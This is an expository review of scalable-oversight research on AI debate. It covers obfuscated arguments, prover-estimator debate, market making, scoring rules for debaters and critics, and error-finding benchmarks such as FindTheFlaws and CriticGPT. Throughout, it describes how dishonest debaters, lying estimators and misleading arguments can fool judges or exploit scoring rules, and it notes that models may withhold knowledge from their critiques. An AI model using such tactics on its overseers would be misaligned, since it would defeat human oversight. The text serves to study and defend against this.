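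Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring trick to work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. In physics, though, an expert's only reason for suspicion may be a feeling, after many similar problems, that an approach will get messy, and a layperson cannot check that. The team believed it could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question it studied, but it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the tactic exists than of how often it would work.

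Amplification has the same weakness. As Barnes explained in a comment on *Debate update*, its version of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. If a person asks a model about each of the 100 steps above, the model may well call every step true, since each looks 99% likely. The person then combines these answers into a wrong conclusion. A sound split could produce the same 100 answers, and telling the two splits apart may require working through the whole tree.

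A checker can go through every step of an argument that is short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Randomly searching for errors can also work on a longer argument if its conclusion would be wrong only when many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. This problem is still an obstacle for plans that rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need to give a model the right training objective.

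### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic never has to find the error. The proposer becomes a prover, and the critic becomes an estimator that only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
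2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
5. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

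Step 3 requires probabilities for combinations because separate probabilities cannot express what an honest critic knows about an obfuscated argument. For the 100 steps, the estimator can give a 1% probability to each of the 100 combinations in which exactly one step is false. Each step then has a 99% probability of being true, but the probability that all of them are true is zero. The 2020 rules had a simpler version of this, in which a debater could call one claim 50% likely and a second claim impossible if the first was true.

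The prover's gains are the estimator's losses. At the start, the prover receives a small reward if a random draw from the estimator's probability matches the prover's answer. After each split, a random draw from the estimator's combinations decides which subclaims count as true, and this settles whether the current claim counts as true (1) or false (0). The prover then receives:

reward = stake × direction × (outcome − earlier estimate)

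The direction is +1 if the prover said the earlier estimate was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The prover gains when the estimator contradicts itself in the direction the prover predicted. At the last level, the judge's verdict supplies the outcome. The stakes grow at every level, so an estimator that lies early loses more when it is caught later.

How fast the stakes grow depends on the stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being answered wrongly, the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ per level and reach 1 at the last level.

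### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that most of nine studies show that a drug works, and six of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in at least two of those six. An estimator can deny the claim while staying as close to the truth as possible by spreading the two errors evenly, which lowers its probability for each of the six studies from 100% to 67%. An error of one third per study is enough to flip the conclusion, so ρ is 3. With a single split, the stakes are 1/9 at the start, 1/3 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's check.

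| Situation | Start | Consistency check | Judge's check | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, estimator honest | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Claim true, estimator denies it throughout | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Claim true, estimator denies it but rates the studies honestly | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Claim false, neither side knows which studies are sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 on average |

If the estimator denies a true claim throughout, the prover picks one of the six studies and says that study's 67% is too low. The judge confirms the study, and the prover gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The estimator loses just as much if it admits the truth halfway through, because its ratings of the studies then contradict its first estimate. It does best to be honest from the start and lose only 1/9.

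In the last row, the prover claims that most of the nine studies are sound, although only four are, and neither side knows which four. The estimator denies the claim and gives each study a 4/9 probability of being sound. The prover gains nothing on average, whichever study it picks and whichever direction it names, so the estimator wins without identifying any bad study.

### What the theorem guarantees

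If an honest prover's splits are stable and it can answer every subclaim, it earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ with d levels of splitting, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly. With the stakes in the example, a prover that is right 60% of the time would earn at most about 0.07 per debate, compared with 0.11 for one that is always right. Training a prover against such an estimator therefore rewards correct answers.

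The first version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others, when it should have used each subclaim's overall probability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. It also requires an estimator that has adapted to the current prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times per prover update. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because its procedure requires the true answers at every step. Its bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. For nine studies, that factor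 alone is about 134 million.

A reader of the *Prover-Estimator Debate* announcement (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes that the two models are similar and that the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

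### Which arguments the condition excludes

The protocol helps little with an argument in which every step must hold. Suppose the 100 steps from earlier are all true and the prover is honest. A dishonest estimator can claim that one step is false, equally likely to be any of them, and so rate each step at 99%. The prover picks a step, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains only 1/100. With the stakes used for the nine studies, the estimator loses that 1/100 but avoids a loss of 1/9, so it does better by lying.

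Setting ρ to 100 would again remove the incentive to lie, but it would also cut the honest prover's guaranteed reward to 1 in 10,000, which is too weak a signal to train on efficiently. Splitting the proof in half repeatedly does not help, because although each split has a ρ of only 2, these factors multiply across the levels and their product matches the number of steps.

An unstable argument therefore tends to lose even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot tell which unstable arguments are true. They consider stability a natural condition where people's judgements are imprecise, because a conclusion that depends on every one of many rough judgements deserves suspicion anyway. They suggest requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using prover-estimator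 debate for the rest.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked why it should not count as a significant advance, given that a dishonest prover can no longer win by obfuscation. Barnes answered that the hard part had always been recognising sound arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated.

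The protocol's practical value therefore depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes allowed that the honest debaters of 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also mentioned the hope of a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw if there were one. For instance, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so their failure to find an error in a long proof is stronger evidence that there is none than a failure to find a factor of a large number.

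### A simpler protocol and a first implementation

Li and colleagues' random-sampling protocol (October 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but doesn't need an opinion on whether any of them is true.

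Better scoring alone will not solve the problem for arguments in which every step must hold, because Li and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. Complexity theorists have overcome similar barriers by using the inner workings of the procedure that gives the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, which would mean reading its "code", but they leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption about human judgement might be enough.

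In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the untrained model's. The larger models did no better. In a debate that Guan and Hou published from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator rated everything near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

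Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale does not explain the failure. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because the models were small, the checkers' verdicts were noisy, and the estimator was trained on the accuracy of its probabilities instead of on the protocol's payoffs. They do not regard the results as a refutation of the protocol. Their debates were also too shallow to hide an error in, and they built no questions with deliberately hidden flaws, so the work doesn't show whether a trained estimator would hold up against an obfuscated argument.

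## Scoring an argument by how much it helps the judge

To train or compare debaters, a developer has to give each argument a numerical score. Prover-estimator debate bases these scores on the probabilities of subclaims, but in most debates the developer has only the judge's view of the main answer. A score can measure whether the argument won, how far it moved the judge, or whether it left the judge closer to the truth. These measures can rank two arguments in opposite orders.

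### Five scores for two arguments

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a judge gives the true one a probability of 0.60. An honest argument raises this to 0.80. In a separate session, a misleading argument for the false answer lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30. Below, p₀ and p₁ are the judge's probabilities for the true answer before and after an argument.

| Score | Formula | Honest argument | Misleading argument |
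|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 1 if the judge picks the debater's answer, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vote share | Votes for the debater's answer / all votes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Movement | p₁ − p₀, ignoring the sign | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Change in log score | ln p₁ − ln p₀ | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Improvement in the revised answer | Quality after − quality before | 0 | −1 |

The vote shares are based on the assumption that a judge who votes many times picks each answer in proportion to its probability. In the last row, the judge's answer has a quality of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

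Both arguments win, and the misleading one counts as more persuasive when measured by movement. Only the last two scores depend on which answer is true. The revised answer is a coarse measure here. The judge already leaned toward the right answer, so the honest argument gets no credit.

The log score of a belief is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true answer. It is 0 for a judge who is certain of the true answer, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The score is strictly proper, which means that a judge's expected score is highest only when it reports its real belief. A judge who believes an answer with probability q but reports p has an expected score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. Researchers who want to avoid infinite penalties often use the Brier score, which is based on squared error. In the example,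 the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04 after the honest argument and rises to 0.49 after the misleading one.

Changes in log score add up over a debate. If the misleading argument lowers the judge's probability for the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.30 and a rebuttal then raises it to 0.80, the rebuttal scores 0.98 and the whole exchange scores 0.29, the same as the honest argument alone. Scoring by total movement would give the exchange 0.80, although the judge's probability rose by only 0.20 overall.

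The log score gives much more credit for rescuing a nearly hopeless belief than for perfecting a good one. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.41, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.05. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) has the opposite emphasis in its reward for critics, on the grounds that the last improvements to a good answer are the hardest:

gain = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

Here s₀ and s₁ are the answer's quality scores before and after revision, and η is a small constant. With η close to zero, raising the score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. This suits a critic whose job is to find subtle flaws in good work.

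### What a win rate measures

Researchers usually average wins into a win rate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines it as the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of sides because some answers are easier to defend. It measures judge accuracy separately, in debates between two copies of the same debater. The same win rate can occur with very different levels of judge accuracy, since two equally skilled debaters who swap sides will each win half the time whether the judge is always right or always wrong.

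A raw win also depends on the question and the speaking order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates between four models on 145 questions of morality and opinion, judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. When they argued simultaneously, it chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, across all pairings and with each model defending both sides. Swapping sides and speaking order makes the comparison between debaters fairer, but it does not show whether either deserved to win.

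### Paying for movement: market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a variant of debate in which the size of the movement is the reward. It involves a person and two models. For a yes-or-no question:

1. A predictor estimates the probability that the person will eventually answer yes.
2. An adversary writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
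3. The predictor makes a new estimate that takes the argument into account, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final view. Training pushes the predictor's estimate at every step towards that view.

The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The name comes from a comparison with a betting market. The predictor sets the price of a share that pays $1 if the person ends up saying yes. A trader who can move the price by revealing an argument profits from a large move in either direction, by buying "yes" before a rise or "no" before a fall. When the price moves from p₀ to p₁, each dollar staked earns p₁/p₀ − 1 on a rise and (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) − 1 on a fall. If the prices in the example above moved with the judge's belief, the trader would earn 33 cents per dollar by revealing the honest argument and 75 cents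 by revealing the misleading one.

The predictor limits the reward for a misleading argument because it predicts the person's final view. If a rebuttal would undo the argument's effect, a good predictor will account for that in advance and barely change its estimate. Once no argument can change the estimate, it approximates what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant.

That belief can still be false. Suppose a person is estimating the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary truthfully reveals that two of them are 20 and 30, but lies about having picked them at random. The person extrapolates to 2,500, but the real sum is about 1,000. If no later argument persuades the person that the sample was rigged, the adversary earns a reward for the lie and the predictor earns one for predicting that it would work. Hubinger acknowledged that people might find false arguments more convincing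 than true ones, and suggested adding cross-examination, so that exposing an earlier lie in a later argument could earn a reward.

The adversary must also care only about its current step. One that plans ahead could push the estimate down to 0.30 and then up to 0.80 to be rewarded for 0.80 of total movement, or it could release its information in small pieces. Paul Christiano had raised the problem of releasing information in pieces in response to an earlier idea, Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, which proposed paying an informant for changing your mind. Hubinger thought that developers could detect planning across steps more easily than planning across whole debates.

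A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making is less powerful than debate because the person must work out the answer from the arguments, not just pick the better of two. If the person can add only two numbers at a time, debate can settle a sum of N numbers with a transcript whose length is proportional to log N, while market making needs one proportional to N. One suggested fix lets the adversary cite the predictor's estimates for smaller sums, but the person must then trust estimates they cannot check.

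Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without a person. One copy of a model estimated the probability that a claim was true, and another copy argued to shift the estimate. They stopped after ten estimates, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. Across five tests, accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each lost accuracy on four of the five. The baseline was the model's first estimate, so some of the gains may have come from answering again. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies took part in good faith, and they did not test deceptive arguments, which are the main risk of rewarding arguments for shifting the judge's estimate.

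### What a debater gains by telling the truth

A reward for debaters should pay more for defending the true answer than for defending a false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this advantage with the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In the example with two arguments they are 0.80 and 0.70, which gives an ASD of 0.13. The debater does slightly better by being honest, even though a judge who heard each argument half the time would lose an average of 0.20 in log score. ASD therefore measures the debater's incentive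 to be honest, and a positive value does not mean the arguments helped the judge.

The ASD is zero for a judge who believes whatever a model says, even if the judge's accuracy is high. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which side to argue on a sample of school maths problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

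Their demonstration used 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. The Claude models sometimes had a calculator, which the judge lacked. They calculated ASD from Brier scores, which simplifies it to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)).

| Method | ASD | p(true) − p(false) |
|---|---|---|
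| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |

Debate had the highest scores, but its lead over the judge alone was small. The unaided judge's score difference of 0.62 means it gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.81, and simultaneous debate raised this to about 0.85. With only 100 questions and one judge, this is weak evidence for debate. Consultancy's low scores are more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, although the consultants also worked from a different prompt.

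More persuasive debaters were associated with a higher ASD, but the comparison covered only five set-ups. The method also relies on models lying when told to, and a model with its own reasons to lie might lie differently. Finally, an average can hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also tracking the worst cases, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past a judge could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

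### Scoring a critique by the revision that follows

Another way to score a critique is to see whether it leads to a better answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a model revise its answer several times after reading a critique, and a judge model compare each revision with the original. With M revisions, the critique's utility is:

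utility = (1/M) × Σ preference(revision, original)

The preference is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Yu and colleagues used five revisions and made each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the revision wins seven of the ten comparisons, ties one and loses two, the utility is the average preference, 0.75.

Training on this score raised the average utility of a small Llama 2 model's critiques from 70.8% to 81.1%. However, models that revised their answers without an outside critic scored 72.6%. Most of a critique's apparent utility can therefore come from revising, so the fairer measure is the gain over revising without the critique, which was 8.5 percentage points after training.

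*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) separates the critic's effect on a revision from the reviser's. In writing tasks, a judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the resulting revisions were on average little better. Given the same critiques, larger revising models improved the text much more than smaller ones did. A capable model may improve its answer without using the critique, and a weak one may be unable to make the changes a good critique suggests.

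Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model read the task, the original answer, the critique and the revision. The judge gave a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. This method assigns credit better, but the score still comes from a model, and a critic could learn to exploit it. *RefCritic* (2025) reduces that risk in maths by also rewarding the critic for a correct verdict on the original solution.

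The same approach works for a judge if its verdict is treated as the answer being revised. The developer records the judge's verdict before and after it reads a critique and compares both with the truth. The critic should get no credit for a change the judge would have made on a second look anyway, so the comparison also needs a control in which the judge reconsiders without the critique.

### Asking a weak critic not to mislead

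The critic has an easier task in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). It only has to suggest a direction for revision that does not mislead, such as checking a boundary case or looking for a missing condition, without having to solve the problem, find the error or judge the answer. The stronger model then uses its own knowledge to revise the answer.

In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4 revised its answers after critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter version. Its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. In another, a Qwen3 model that solved 40% of competition maths problems on its own raised a larger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems out of 60.

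Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of a critique matters by using known answers to pick out the "best" and "worst" critiques. A "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "worst" critique had done the reverse. They then reused these critiques on other attempts at the same problem. The figures below are the percentage of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts.

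| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Written for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The worst critiques eliminated the benefit on GPQA Diamond, but on IFEval even the worst critiques led to scores ten percentage points higher than no critique. This suggests that much of the gain on IFEval came from trying again. Jin and colleagues could have settled this by testing revision without a critique, but they did not. Counting success in any of 16 attempts is also a generous measure, since a judge would still have to work out which attempt was right.

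Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to give its improved answers without a critique. They kept only critiques that were relevant and useful and that led to a correct revised answer. Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training. Although the critic was a weak model, filtering its critiques required the correct answers. For a question that nobody can answer, a developer would need some other way to tell which critiques mislead.

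### Rubrics for clarity, rebuttal and style

A rubric scores the qualities of an argument without asking what the argument does to the judge's belief. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, score debaters on emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance, and average each score over the rounds of a debate. They add two scores intended to be objective:

fact score = factual claims that a web search supports / all factual claims

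logic score = conclusions that follow by formal rules / all conclusions

Their system correlated 44% more strongly with expert judgements than earlier methods did. However, a misleading argument can still score high. If an argument makes ten factual claims and only the decisive one is false, its fact score is 0.90. Its logic score can also be high, because a conclusion can follow perfectly from a false premise. The same problem affects rubrics for rebuttals, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which scores each challenge and reply on whether its premises support its conclusion.

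Judges may also give most weight to the qualities that are easiest to see. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, told GPT-4 to consider clarity, facts, rebuttals, logic and several other factors when judging debates on 25 open topics. When they asked it for the main reason for each verdict, clarity and coherence were the most decisive. Three student volunteers agreed with 81.3% of GPT-4's verdicts in one set of debates. But the topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, had no settled answers, so the students and GPT-4 may have agreed because they liked the same kinds of argument. Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge may pick the model that seems more factual.

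Arguments that score higher on a rubric can be less persuasive. Carro and colleagues identified which side of each question a model consistently took, then had it argue both sides. GPT-5 rated the arguments for the opposite side as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, but the models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they consistently took. The questions had no correct answers, so neither result shows which arguments would have helped a judge.

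A developer can test a rubric on debates with known answers by checking whether arguments with higher rubric scores raise the judge's log score more. If they do not, training on the rubric will make debaters better at presentation, including those presenting false answers.

### When nobody knows the true answer

Log scores, ASD and the filter for weak critiques all need the true answer, which is missing in the cases where oversight matters most. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) explains that researchers developed strictly proper scores for questions whose outcome will eventually be known, such as whether a stock index rose. A developer can measure usefulness on questions with known answers and assume that the results carry over to other questions, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a method may do well only where the truth is available.

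A better-informed judgement can stand in for the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, pay forecasters according to how well their predictions match those of a carefully chosen participant with more information. If that participant gives an answer a probability of r, a prediction of p scores:

r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

In a debate, the reference could be an expert who spends a day on a question that the judge has to settle in ten minutes. If the expert gives the true answer a probability of 0.90, the honest argument from the start of this section gains 0.19 and the misleading one loses 0.57. If the expert has been fooled and gives the true answer only 0.20, the honest argument loses 0.50 and the misleading one gains 0.31. The expert should therefore have evidence that the debaters did not supply. Otherwise a debater could raise its own reward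 by misleading the expert, much as a trader could profit by manipulating a market that pays out on its own final price.

Limits on what debaters can say also help the judge. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies debates in which the true state of the world restricts the arguments available to each side. The side that is right will generally have more and better arguments, and the designer looks for the rule that best uses this advantage. For example, if debaters can quote only real passages from a document, the lack of a supporting quotation is evidence against a claim. This works less well when a few real quotations can support a false answer.

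An imperfect checker can replace the truth if its error rate is known. Suppose a checker identifies the true answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. The developer works out what an argument would earn if the checker were right (a) and if it were wrong (b), and pays:

(0.9a − 0.1b) / 0.8

For the honest argument, a is +0.29 and b is −0.69 when the checker picks the true answer, so the debater receives 0.41. When the checker picks the false answer, a and b swap places and the debater loses 0.82. The average over many questions is +0.29, the same score the argument would receive if the truth were known. The correction works only if the checker's errors are unrelated to the arguments. If the misleading argument also leads the checker to pick the false answer, the error rate on that question is much higher than 10%, and the formula rewards the debater for the deception.

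## Finding the faulty step in an argument

A judge can reject a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with it, so a verdict on the final answer tests only whether the judge can detect an error. Locating the error and explaining it are separate tasks. Recursive debate needs a critic that can also locate errors, and anyone who wants to correct the answer needs the explanation.

Here is a faulty solution to the earlier problem in which y is three quarters of x, x^y = y^x, and x + y is a fraction r/s in lowest terms:

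1. x = (4/3)⁴ = 256/81.
2. y = ¾ × 256/81 = 64/27.
3. Since 64/27 = 192/81, x + y = 438/81 = 146/27.
4. Therefore r + s = 146 + 27 = 173.

The correct answer is 529. The mistake is in step 3, where 256 + 192 should be 448. Judges could reject the solution for any of these reasons:

| Judge's reason | Right step? | True reason? | Answer after the judge's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 should give y = 64/81 | No | No | 401 |
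| Step 3 is wrong because 64/27 = 128/81 | Yes | No | 155 |
| Step 3 is wrong because 256 + 192 = 448 | Yes | Yes | 529 |

All three verdicts are correct and would earn the same reward in training, but only the last judge's correction leads to the right answer.

Real models also reach correct verdicts this way. *ProofVerifier* (2026) gives an example of a model that repeats itself while checking a geometry proof, calls the proof messy, and says that step 4 contains a wrong derivation without identifying one. It then correctly concludes that the proof is wrong. A reward based only on the verdict would reinforce this behaviour, so the system uses another model to catch incoherent checking. This second model would not catch the judge who gives 64/81 as the value of y, because that judge's objection is coherent.

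### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five groups of long solutions with annotated errors, for testing error detection and explanation separately. A longer version (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotation process.

| Group | Material | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, 80% of them wrong | Two clinicians reviewed each answer, taking a median of 29 minutes per question |
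| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and deceptive solutions to 191 science questions | Specialists, most with PhDs, made the errors subtler and marked the first one |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and corrupted solutions to 95 maths, science and finance questions | The researchers checked each inserted error and its location |
| Python650 | Programs for 648 competition problems, half with a bug, and arguments for and against each program | Two programmers judged each program and then reviewed both arguments |
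| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | At least two specialists reviewed every sentence |

Even experts often disagreed. Recchia and colleagues therefore did not score the 97 medical questions for which neither clinician chose the official answer, or the CELS sentences to which only one reviewer objected.

In the match task, a model judges whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, it describes the error in a flawed solution, and a Claude model decides whether that description agrees with the expert's. The match scores below are F1 scores for correct solutions, one of the two scores that macro-F1 averages. The error-grading scores are the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model identified the expert's error.

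| Test | Match: best model | Match: experts | Error grading: best model | Error grading: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | – | 69% | 79%* |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 87% | 91%* |
| Python650, programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Python650, arguments | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| CELS Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
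| CELS Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The starred figures come from OpenAI's o3 model, not from people. The model received the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and had to find the first error. Even with this help, it disagreed with the solutions' authors on about a fifth of the GPQA questions. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about which step counts as the first error.

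F1 and percentages cannot be compared directly, but the 2025 version also reports how many flawed solutions each model rejected. These are its results on GPQA Diamond Plus:

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Expert's error identified | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
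| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught a high share of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. For at least 42% of the flawed solutions, it gave the right verdict without identifying the error the expert had marked. Disagreement over which error comes first can explain only part of these misses, because a model that saw both solutions with their labels identified the expert's marked error 74% of the time.

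### Checking an argument about a solution

A debate judge often has to assess a critic's argument about a solution as well as the solution itself. Python650 tests this by giving the model a problem, a program and an argument that the program is right or wrong. The model must say whether the argument reaches the right conclusion and, if not, what is wrong with the argument. The best model identified the expert's error in 77% of the arguments with a wrong conclusion.

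A harder version contains only arguments that reach the right conclusion for a bad reason, such as one that correctly says a program has a bug but names the wrong bug. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these cases, and the human baseline was 26%. The reference answers are less reliable here, because in most cases only one of the two programmers had noticed a flaw. But Recchia and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments whose conclusion was right.

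Programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 GPT-4 arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program. A judge who already agrees with a critic's conclusion has little reason to examine how the critic reached it, so a debate that rewards only correct verdicts can teach critics to give false reasons.

### The first critique models

Researchers at OpenAI began training models to write critiques before they had models that could check advanced science. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People looking for flaws in these summaries found about 50% more when they could see eight critiques written by a model.

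More criticisms are not necessarily better ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers considered 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided reviewers', so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the rest.

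To test whether models report all the flaws they can detect, the same work compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and people rated how serious the valid criticisms were. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models had relevant knowledge they did not put into words. The estimates may also have reflected a general impression of quality that did not correspond to any particular flaw.

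### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the critic learned from their rankings. The programmers could compare the critiques more easily because they knew where the bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the raters agreed less often.

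CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

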